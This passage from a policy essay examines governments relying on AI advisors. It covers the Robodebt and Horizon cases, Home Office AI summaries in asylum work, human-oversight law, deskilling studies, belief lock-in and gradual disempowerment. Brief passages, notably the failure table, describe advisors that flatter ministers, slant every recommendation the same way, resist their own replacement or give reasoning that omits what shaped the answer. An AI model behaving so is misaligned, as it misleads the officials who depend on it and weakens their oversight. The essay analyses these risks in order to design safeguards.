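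This kind of rubber-stamping is reasonable when the subordinate mostly wants what the superior wants. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are likely in a crisis. In their model, a superior who checks everything discourages staff from investigating, since she may overrule them anyway. This problem seems smaller with AI. Overruling an AI advisor presumably doesn't reduce the effort it puts into later advice, so ministers could check more of its advice without making it worse.

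When a minister defers to an AI system, parliament still questions the minister, who has formal authority and can be dismissed but can't explain the decision. Dismissal can't punish the AI system. It can produce an explanation on request, but the experiments on slanted estimates showed that a model's written reasoning may omit what shaped its answer.

### Blame as a reason to follow advice

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman favors AI advice partly because he thinks a trusted advisor would protect officials from blame when they follow its advice. Politicians could also cite the advice to defend controversial decisions.

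The benefit could be large. Suppose a health official must decide whether to recommend suspending flights. Without AI advice, a needless suspension would bring the official 8 units of blame, because airlines and tourists would be furious. Letting in a dangerous virus would bring only 2, because people would probably blame the virus. Now suppose a respected public AI advisor recommends suspension. An official who follows the advice gets 1 unit of blame if the suspension turns out to be needless, and one who ignores it and lets in the virus gets 10.

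| | No AI advice | AI publicly advises suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a needless suspension | 8 | 1 |
| Blame for letting in a dangerous virus | 2 | 10 |
| A blame-averse official suspends if the chance of danger exceeds | 80% | 9% |

If letting in the virus does four times as much harm to the country as a needless suspension, the official should suspend flights whenever the chance of danger is above 20%. The advice keeps the official from waiting until the chance is above 80%, as they otherwise would, which is far too late.

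But this protection also covers an official who follows bad advice. Suppose the official learns that half the patients work at the same poultry plant, a fact missing from the advisor's data, and now puts the chance of danger at 15%. The country would be better off keeping the flights, but the official still does better personally by suspending them, because 15% is above the 9% threshold at which suspending becomes the better choice for the official.

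Shulman would probably reply, in line with his point about politicians and vaccines, that voters would blame officials for ignoring reliable advice. That is a good answer to the worry that officials will ignore good advice, but it also gives them more reason to defer to the advisor despite what they know themselves. If the blame for wrongly ignoring the advisor rises from 10 to 40, the official follows its recommendation to suspend whenever the chance of danger is above about 2%, and what they know about the poultry plant hardly matters.

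The official could tell the advisor about the plant and ask again. That would often work, provided there is time and the official realises that the advisor lacks this fact. Deference also does little harm if the advisor is so reliable that officials almost never know better. This may be true of routine questions, but it is harder to establish for the novel ones that crises raise.

Blame probably wouldn't follow the quality of the advice so closely, either. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a fraud detection system in a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the firms the system identified as fraudulent didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. Officials there could evidently neglect good advice without much difficulty.

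Officials have also cited AI without showing that it was reliable. Tasmania's planning minister supported a contentious luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because of the jobs the company said it would create. The state's treasury questioned the figures. According to The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, an opinion piece from the Australia Institute, planning officials said they had deemed the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot. It isn't clear, according to the piece, how Copilot was equipped to do this analysis. Shulman assumes an advisor with a public record that everyone has reason to trust, but officials can seek the same protection by citing any system that sounds impartial.

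### Robodebt and Horizon

Governments deferred to faulty computer systems long before they had language models. Two such cases show how long it can take to hold anyone accountable.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging turns $26,000 in earnings into $1,000 every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Recipients then had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

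The Australian government raised unlawful debts of more than A$1.7 billion against over 400,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that departmental lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law didn't allow debts based on income averaging. Responsibility was spread across two departments, several ministers and many officials. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

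The Point argues that people in government abandoned their own responsibility in favour of a supposedly objective process. It adds that even an early version of ChatGPT could have spotted the flaw in the calculation. That may be right, and it counts in favour of AI advice. But the government already had correct advice from its own lawyers, and for years nobody faced consequences for disregarding it. The public didn't know about the warning, so voters didn't apply the pressure that Shulman expects from them.

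In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Software faults made money appear to be missing from branches. The subpostmasters who ran those branches were contractually liable for shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which subpostmasters could rarely provide because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the data. The High Court found in 2019 that the faults could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

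The subpostmasters were almost exactly what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since they were the people closest to the system and had the least control over it. In both the Horizon and Robodebt cases, an institution treated a computer's output as correct and left individuals to prove it wrong. Neither case involved an AI advisor, since Robodebt largely replaced officials' judgment and Horizon only kept accounts.

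### AI summaries in British asylum cases

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, now uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model in asylum casework. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries applicants fled. A caseworker still decides each claim, so the tools are AI advisors in a broad sense, although they analyse evidence rather than recommend an outcome.

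*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries an AI tool generated between April and July. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts the number checked at 203. The percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases in that period. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the true share could be higher.

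Of the 203 summaries, 22% failed the first assessment. Experts then reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, or about 15% of the original sample. If the sample was random, the true failure rate is probably between roughly 10% and 20%. Checking a small percentage of summaries is therefore enough to estimate how often the tool fails, but it does little for the people whose summaries were wrong, because almost none of those summaries went to an expert who could catch the error.

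Caseworkers are supposed to catch the remaining bad summaries, and they can report them to a dedicated inbox. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that the inbox received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 unfit ones. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these and gone back to the transcript without reporting them, but so few reports give little reassurance that they did.

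Some of the most serious errors may not count as failures. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as explaining that a summary fails if experts find it unhelpful for getting to know a case or score it low for consistency. The experts also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. A caseworker reading a fluent summary has no particular reason to suspect that a threat or an arrest is missing from it.

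### The Home Office's answer

In a written answer of 28 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers can use the summary tool only as an aid, not to decide a claim, and must read all the evidence before deciding. Quality checks on decisions assess whether the caseworker considered every document.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that AI summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes when reviewing a transcript, without any apparent effect on the quality of decisions. No caseworker interviewed felt that a summary had influenced a decision, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. Technical specialists had also reviewed every summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial is weak evidence of how the tool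 would perform when most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked.

Illingworth argues that the claim that the tool saves time is in tension with the claim that caseworkers read everything, because the time saved comes out of reading the transcript. This is partly right. The 32% saving implies that the time to review a transcript fell from about 72 minutes to 49, so caseworkers still spent most of the usual time on it. Several said that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, which could have helped them read the whole transcript faster. But some may also have skimmed parts that the summary seemed to cover, and they would have missed anything it omitted from those parts.

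The bigger weakness in the Home Office's answer is that asylum applicants, who are best placed to notice an error in the summary, don't see it. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI was used. If a caseworker refuses a claim because of a missing fact, the applicant can appeal, but may not know that the summary caused the error. In March 2026 three barristers concluded that failing to tell applicants about the AI use was likely to be unlawful, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. Open Rights Group commissioned their opinion, which is not a court ruling.

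The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit and says that the tools are still in early deployment. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an audit. Suspension could leave people waiting longer if it slowed the system, but the tools' time savings are uncertain outside the trial. Since April, the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, although that could have many causes besides AI.

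### Requiring a human to review the advice

Lawmakers' usual remedy is to require a person to review an AI system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

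These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, which include asylum and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act doesn't bind the British Home Office. It also exempts military systems, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI that advises a cabinet on general policy. The advice with the widest consequences could therefore fall outside Article 14.

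Article 14 is right to address automation bias. But a law can require that caseworkers be able to override a system without ensuring that they notice when they should. Being aware of automation bias may not help them much if they have dozens more files to finish that week.

Another approach comes from European data protection law, which restricts significant decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score, even if the lender formally makes the final decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority. This test would be hard to apply to a cabinet because nobody measures how strongly ministers draw on the advice.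 The law also protects individuals rather than whole populations.

The United Arab Emirates' decree-law on AI in federal bodies goes further in one respect. It requires human review of AI-generated recommendations and procedures as well as decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Covering recommendations is sensible, since a recommendation can settle a matter long before anyone signs it. But the government also wants to be fast. Two weeks earlier, it had unveiled an AI platform meant to help with this, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Careful review takes time, so review and speed will conflict whenever a reviewer has doubts about a file that a superior wants finished.

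Ben Green doubts that requiring human oversight works at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to wrong outputs and override correct ones. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected and can then blame the human overseers when something goes wrong.

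Suppose a tool gets 15 files in 100 wrong, and a parliament would never accept more than five errors. Officials promise that a person will review each file, and parliament approves the tool because it expects reviewers to catch at least ten of the errors. If they catch only three, 12 errors remain. Parliament would have rejected the tool without the promise of review, so the safeguard has left people worse off.

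Green's first objection is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. In the experiments on human-AI combinations, people who were better at a task than the AI tended to improve on its results, and the Dutch civil servants showed no automation bias. Review by a skilled person with enough time can work. But the second objection holds if governments approve systems without finding out how often reviewers fail, even if review sometimes works.

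Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all, present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get approval from the public or its representatives. A cabinet with hours to decide couldn't meet this standard, but it could do so months earlier, when it chose the advisor. The Home Office could also gather the evidence fairly easily. It could take 200 closed cases, delete one important fact from each summary, and see how many caseworkers notice.

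## Whether faster correction creates errors that cannot be corrected

Supporters of AI advice expect it to help governments notice and fix mistakes sooner. Critics can reply that the same speed produces new mistakes, some of which nobody can undo. An uncorrectable error is one that people notice too late, or that they notice only when they no longer have the power to reverse it. The argument that AI advice leads to such errors has four premises:

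1. To correct an error, a government has to notice it, trace its cause, be able to act, and act before the result is fixed.
2. AI advice speeds up decisions more than it speeds up noticing that they were wrong.
3. Governments that rely on AI advice gradually lose the ability to correct it.
4. Some of the decisions made this way become permanent.

If all four premises are true, a government could make fewer mistakes per decision with AI than without it and still accumulate more mistakes that it can never undo. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

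### Premise one: correction takes four steps

Suppose the cabinet suspends flights because of the unexplained pneumonia, although the patients caught it from poultry. To correct the mistake, someone has to notice that the illness isn't spreading between people. Someone then has to find out that the AI advisor's briefing left out the poultry plant, or the next briefing may have a similar gap. The cabinet must still have the authority and staff to lift the suspension, and it must lift it before the airlines go bankrupt.

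Each failure of advice makes at least one of these steps harder:

| Failure | Step it mainly weakens | In the flights case |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Noticing | Asked whether the suspension is working, the advisor stresses the favourable figures |
| Subtle misalignment | Tracing the cause | Each recommendation is defensible, so nobody sees that they all lean the same way |
| Capture | Being able to act | Whoever controls the advisor can withdraw it, or slant its advice on whether to replace it |
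| Overreliance | Noticing | Staff stop phoning the hospitals |
| Underreliance | Acting in time | Ministers ignore a correct warning until an airline has failed |
| Shared errors | Noticing | Every neighbouring country suspends flights too, so there is nothing to compare with |
| Weak accountability | Tracing the cause | No official can explain the ranking |

A government corrects an error only if every step succeeds, so small weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the government corrects about 66% of its errors. At 80% per step, it corrects about 41%. The true figures are probably higher, since a government that is good at one step tends to be good at the others.

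The best objection is that governments can often reverse a mistake without diagnosing it. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, and a cabinet could likewise lift the suspension without knowing why the advisor recommended it. This works when the old policy is still available and was better than the new one. But it does nothing to prevent similar mistakes, so the government will have to keep reversing them.

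### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A decision is irreversible if no later decision can restore the earlier situation, or could do so only at an unacceptable cost. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out how irreversibility should affect a choice between acting now and waiting. A government that preserves a wild valley this year can still develop it next year, but it can't restore the valley after developing it. Preserving the valley therefore has an extra benefit, now usually called option value, which is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

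Fisher (1997) sets out a two-period version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley for a hydroelectric dam. The dam would bring $10 million in its first year. After that, there is a 50% chance that electricity demand stays high and the dam is worth another $100 million, and a 50% chance that demand collapses and the government takes a net loss of $60 million. The government will know which outcome it faces by next year.

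Building now is worth 10 + 50 − 30, or $30 million on average. Waiting a year and building only if demand stays high is worth half of $100 million, or $50 million, so the government should wait. But an analyst who forgot that the government would learn about demand during the year would value a later dam at its present average of $20 million and recommend building now. The option value is the $30 million difference between the $50 million and $20 million estimates of what waiting is worth. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, made this mistake of replacing uncertain benefits with their average. An AI advisor asked for its best estimate of each option could easily do the same.

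An irreversible action can still be right if its benefits are large enough to cover the added cost of irreversibility. If the dam brought $40 million in its first year, building at once would be worth $60 million, which would be better than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never denied that irreversible actions can be right.

Faster analysis can strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose an AI advisor could settle the question about demand in three months instead of a year. In the $40 million case, the government would lose only the first $10 million by waiting. It would have a 50% chance of building the dam and collecting the remaining $30 million and the later $100 million. Waiting would therefore be worth $65 million, compared with $60 million for building at once. A government that uses AI only to reach decisions sooner gives up this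 benefit. Fisher points out that information about the future has value only to someone who can still postpone the project.

### Premise two: decisions speed up more than noticing

Detection lag is the time between a wrong decision and when someone able to act learns that it was wrong. If conditions are steady, the number of undetected errors at any time equals the number of decisions per month times the error rate times the detection lag in months.

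| | Decisions per month | Error rate | Detection lag | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 5% | 6 months | 3 |
| With AI, same lag | 100 | 2% | 6 months | 12 |
| With AI, shorter lag | 100 | 2% | 1 month | 2 |

If the government uses AI and the lag stays the same, each decision is less than half as likely to be wrong, but four times as many errors are outstanding. To get back to three outstanding errors, the government would have to cut the lag to six weeks or the error rate to 0.5%.

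Making 98 good decisions a month rather than nine or ten might justify twelve errors. The greater problem is that later decisions build on earlier ones. In the six months it takes to notice a mistake, the first government makes 60 more decisions and the second makes 600. If one in a hundred of these relies on the mistaken decision, the first government will usually have none or one to revisit, and the second will have about six.

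Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up decisions more than it speeds up the detection of errors. Maven let American planners prepare strikes far faster, but the outdated record for the school in Minab went uncorrected. The Emirati government will know whether its Cabinet decides faster long before it knows whether the decisions are better. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. None of this evidence compares how long a government took to detect errors before and after it adopted AI, so it supports the premise but does not show how large the gap is.

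AI can also shorten the lag. A system that reads every hospital report overnight could detect within days that a flight suspension was pointless. The last row of the table shows fewer undetected errors than before the government used AI, so premise two is false when AI checks decisions this well.

However, such checking can shorten only the time people take to notice a decision's effects, not the time those effects take to appear. If decisions need four months to show results, the lag is four months even when people notice the results instantly. With 100 decisions a month and a 2% error rate, eight errors remain undetected. Decisions about schools or alliances may take a decade to show results.

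Checking also helps less when it depends on the original advice. Suppose an AI checker reviews each decision after a month, and any error it misses is discovered after six. With two new errors a month, a checker that catches 90% of them leaves about three undetected at any given time, the same number as without AI. A checker that shares the advisor's blind spots and catches only 40% leaves eight.

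A check is independent to the extent that it would expose an error even if the advisor's data and reasoning were wrong. Asking the same model to review its own recommendation mostly fails this test, and so does asking a second model that reads the same briefing. Comparing a forecast with what happened usually passes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

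### Premise three: reliance weakens the ability to correct

A government may notice a mistake but be unable to fix it because its staff have forgotten how to do the work without the AI advisor. The best-known evidence of such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

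The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A change in the patients is a more plausible explanation. The study was observational, and on 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations as before. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The two centres with the highest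 initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen when a rate that was high by chance returns to normal. Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses in a published reply to letters about it.

In one of those letters, published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. They argue that doctors reallocate their skills when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths may spend more on inspecting hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to do next. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

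A larger study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Some doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

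The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a cabinet than for a hospital. Cabinet staff would use AI every week until a crisis in which it was unavailable or wrong, and would then have to work without it immediately.

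Experiments outside medicine also find short-term losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half had an AI assistant that would give them the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and those who had used it did worse on three further problems. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants' scores with AI also overstated how well they would do alone. A ministry therefore probably can't judge its analysts' own ability from reports they wrote with an AI advisor.

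These experiments were too short to show permanent loss of skill, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out in its review of such work. It also cites a study of school mathematics in which pupils given unrestricted AI did worse when they later worked without it, but a tutor that guided pupils without simply giving answers largely avoided this harm. On present evidence, people who have used AI probably do worse for a while when they work without it, and how much worse depends on how they used it.

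### Feedback between AI advice and human beliefs

Officials could keep their skills and still lose the independent opinions they need to spot a mistake. Suppose the health minister thinks 900 infected travellers have landed and tells an AI advisor that remembers earlier conversations. The advisor takes this into account and later tells the cabinet the number is probably around 850. The minister treats this as independent confirmation, becomes more certain, and tells the advisor so. Both are now more confident, although no new evidence has arrived.

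Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI all try to estimate the same number. In each round, each person gets a new, noisy measurement. The AI learns what each person believes, and each person learns what the AI believes. The people and the AI all treat the beliefs they combine as independent evidence. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated certainty, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means taking that certainty at face value.

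When the AI passes its certainty to *n* people and they pass it back, the certainty is multiplied by *nλ*₁*λ*₂, where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are the weights the AI and each person give to the other's beliefs. If the product is below 1, recycled evidence fades and the group converges on the truth. If it is above 1, recycled evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early beliefs outweigh everything the group learns later. For example, if 20 ministers give the advisor a weight of 0.5 and it gives each of them a weight of 0.2, the product is 2 and beliefs lock in. If the advisor instead gave each minister a weight of 0.04, the product would be 0.4 and the group would converge on the truth.

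In simulations of the model, every run with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value, meaning only one that wasn't exactly right. If the early evidence was good, the group could lock in an answer close enough for any practical purpose but be far too sure of it. The result depends on people never realising that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each source less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

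The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models through a public website. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety declined over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend tended to turn downwards when a new version of a model arrived. When they followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

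This is weak evidence for lock-in, as Qiu and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They don't know why the drops occurred, and users who write about fewer subjects haven't necessarily adopted false beliefs. But the mechanism doesn't require millions of users. A ministry might state in an AI-assisted assessment that the country has enough vaccine. If the advisor later cites that assessment in another briefing, the two documents will agree even though nobody has counted the vials.

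### Gradual disempowerment

The broadest version of premise three concerns whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system plotting against them. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems need people to work, think and fight for them. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and a government funded by taxing those workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative.

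If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that second source of influence disappears. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what citizens want. Firms and ministries that insist on human judgment fall behind those that don't. Each system also weakens the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even if each AI system did what its designers intended.

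People stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, even before it does. A health ministry that expects its AI advisor to be better than any epidemiologist in five years has little reason to train epidemiologists now, and in five years it will need the advisor because it has no epidemiologists. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this argument to institutions that treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay, delegate more, lose the ability to judge for themselves, and finally can't challenge the systems they depend on. Each step is plausible, but the later ones are predictions about institutions that don't exist yet.

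The change could begin while people still appear to be in charge. Sharma, McCain and colleagues expect people working alone to compete with people using AI before they compete with AI working alone. If the people using AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects their own values a little less faithfully than unassisted work would, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person signs off on all of it.

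In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that societies resist sliding towards disaster. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, new political parties, or people who reject AI because they feel it pushing them around. What people do about AI also depends on what they think it will do to them, and experts and the public already disagree widely about that. Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch, reverse and jump, sometimes because people fear a development that hasn't happened.

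Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that the economic, cultural and political pressures reinforce one another, which makes resistance hard to organise. That explains why resistance might fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. Jedlička's objection seems right against anyone who treats the outcome as inevitable. It is less reassuring about uncorrectable errors, because late resistance may fail, and a violent conflict over AI could itself do permanent damage.

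### Premise four: some decisions become permanent

Nobody can reverse the deaths at the school in Minab. Other decisions become permanent for political reasons. For example, a government that grants companies ownership of land on the Moon may later need their consent to change the terms. A loss of expertise is partly reversible, since a ministry that has dismissed its analysts can hire new ones but may need years to train them.

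The standard for an uncorrectable error is much higher for a whole society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI isn't enough, because a society may depend on a technology and still govern it. There is no example yet of AI permanently disempowering a society. The main reason to expect more permanent decisions is MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast that an intelligence explosion would raise questions, such as the control of new weapons, where the first answer may be hard to change.

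The strongest objection is that slow decisions and inaction also lock in errors. In the flights case, if the virus spreads between people, suspending flights is the reversible choice, because the cabinet can lift the suspension later but can't undo the virus's spread through the country. Option value then favours acting at once, which is also how Shulman saw the first weeks of COVID-19. Governments also leave mistakes uncorrected without AI. The law that quashed hundreds of subpostmasters' convictions came 25 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

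Acting can also be the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where nobody can be sure how much there is without drilling exploratory wells. When information comes only from acting, irreversibility no longer favours simply waiting, and the case for acting on some scale is stronger. They think this situation is less common than it sounds, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. It may be more common in public policy. A government can't learn how people respond to a new benefit until it pays the benefit to someone, which is a good reason for the small trials that Popper favoured.

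The comparison should therefore be with real governments, including what they lose through delay. Suppose that one wrong decision in ten becomes permanent, and that a government without AI loses three important chances a year because it acts too late. AI advice reduces these lost chances to one:

| Per year | Without AI | With AI | With AI and weaker correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 120 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
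| Wrong decisions | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong decisions that become permanent | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Chances lost through delay | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total permanent losses | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

In the middle column, AI advice comes out slightly ahead. In the last column, officials have lost some of their ability to correct mistakes, so two wrong decisions in ten become permanent, and AI advice is clearly worse. The numbers are invented, and every loss is counted as equally serious. Still, they show that whether AI advice comes out ahead depends heavily on how often wrong decisions become permanent, which few governments are likely to measure.

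### How fast institutions change

All of this assumes that AI will make governments much faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that this will happen so quickly. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which include most of a cabinet's work.

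If they are right, premise two is much weaker. A cabinet that still needs a budget cycle, a legal review and a parliamentary vote won't go from ten decisions a month to a hundred. If it made 20 decisions a month, with a 2% error rate and a six-month lag, it would have 2.4 undetected errors, fewer than without AI. Slow institutions would also give people more time to respond to the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

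However, some uses of AI need no institutional change. A minister's aide can ask a chatbot for advice today, possibly without anyone recording it. The procedures that slow decisions also slow corrections, unless a government can reverse a policy more easily than adopt one. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every bottleneck. They ask whether drug testing could be faster, and they want serious reforms to institutions more generally. Some of those reforms would presumably remove delays during which people now catch mistakes.

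Kulveit and colleagues would add that competition pushes institutions to remove such delays. This seems most true of companies and armies. No rival will replace a parliament that debates for another week, though its members may feel that the country is falling behind.

### If the premises hold only in part

Either premise two or premise three is enough for the argument when combined with premise four, because each describes a separate way of ending up with errors that nobody fixes. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should think there is a 75% chance that at least one is true. Showing that doctors recover their skills would therefore weaken the argument without defeating it.

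Premise two is most likely to hold where results appear slowly or nobody measures them, as in foreign policy. It probably fails for obvious mistakes, such as those the CDC made with COVID-19 testing. A government could benefit from AI advice on hospital supplies but be harmed by AI advice on alliances, and an overall average would hide the harm.

If the loss of skill is real but temporary, it does harm mainly when the advisor is unavailable or badly wrong. Those times may be rare, but they include the crises in which officials most need their own judgment. Belief feedback could also occur without causing lock-in. In Qiu and colleagues' model, groups below the threshold still reach the truth, though those near the threshold become overconfident along the way.

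Premise four matters even if it holds for very few decisions. Suppose one decision in 50 is irreversible. A government making 1,200 decisions a year with AI then makes 24 irreversible ones, and at a 2% error rate it gets one wrong about every two years. Without AI, it would make two or three irreversible decisions a year, and at a 5% error rate it would get one wrong about every eight years. Most of the danger comes from the 24 irreversible decisions, so slowing down the other 1,176 would give up most of the benefit of AI advice for little extra safety.

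## Ways to keep fast decisions open to correction

If most of the danger comes from a few irreversible decisions, a government can check those carefully and make the rest quickly. Some safeguards take longer than others, and some are better tested. The most useful in an emergency are those that officials can finish months beforehand or carry out in a few minutes.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | Evidence that it works | Rough time needed in a crisis |
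|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers record their own judgement before seeing the advice | Overreliance, sycophancy | Many experiments, mixed results | 5 minutes |
| Someone argues against the leading option | Sycophancy, slanted briefings | A few experiments, fairly promising | 10 to 30 minutes |
| A second advisor from another developer | Capture, subtle misalignment | Limited by shared errors | Up to an hour |
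| Independent audit of a fixed model version | Capture, subtle misalignment | Audits can find planted goals | None, if done beforehand |
| A log that names the decider | Weak accountability | Little direct evidence | A few minutes |
| An expiry date on emergency measures | Uncorrectable errors | Mixed historical record | None until the review |
| Regular practice without AI | Loss of skill | Indirect | None, if done beforehand |

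### Judging before seeing the advice

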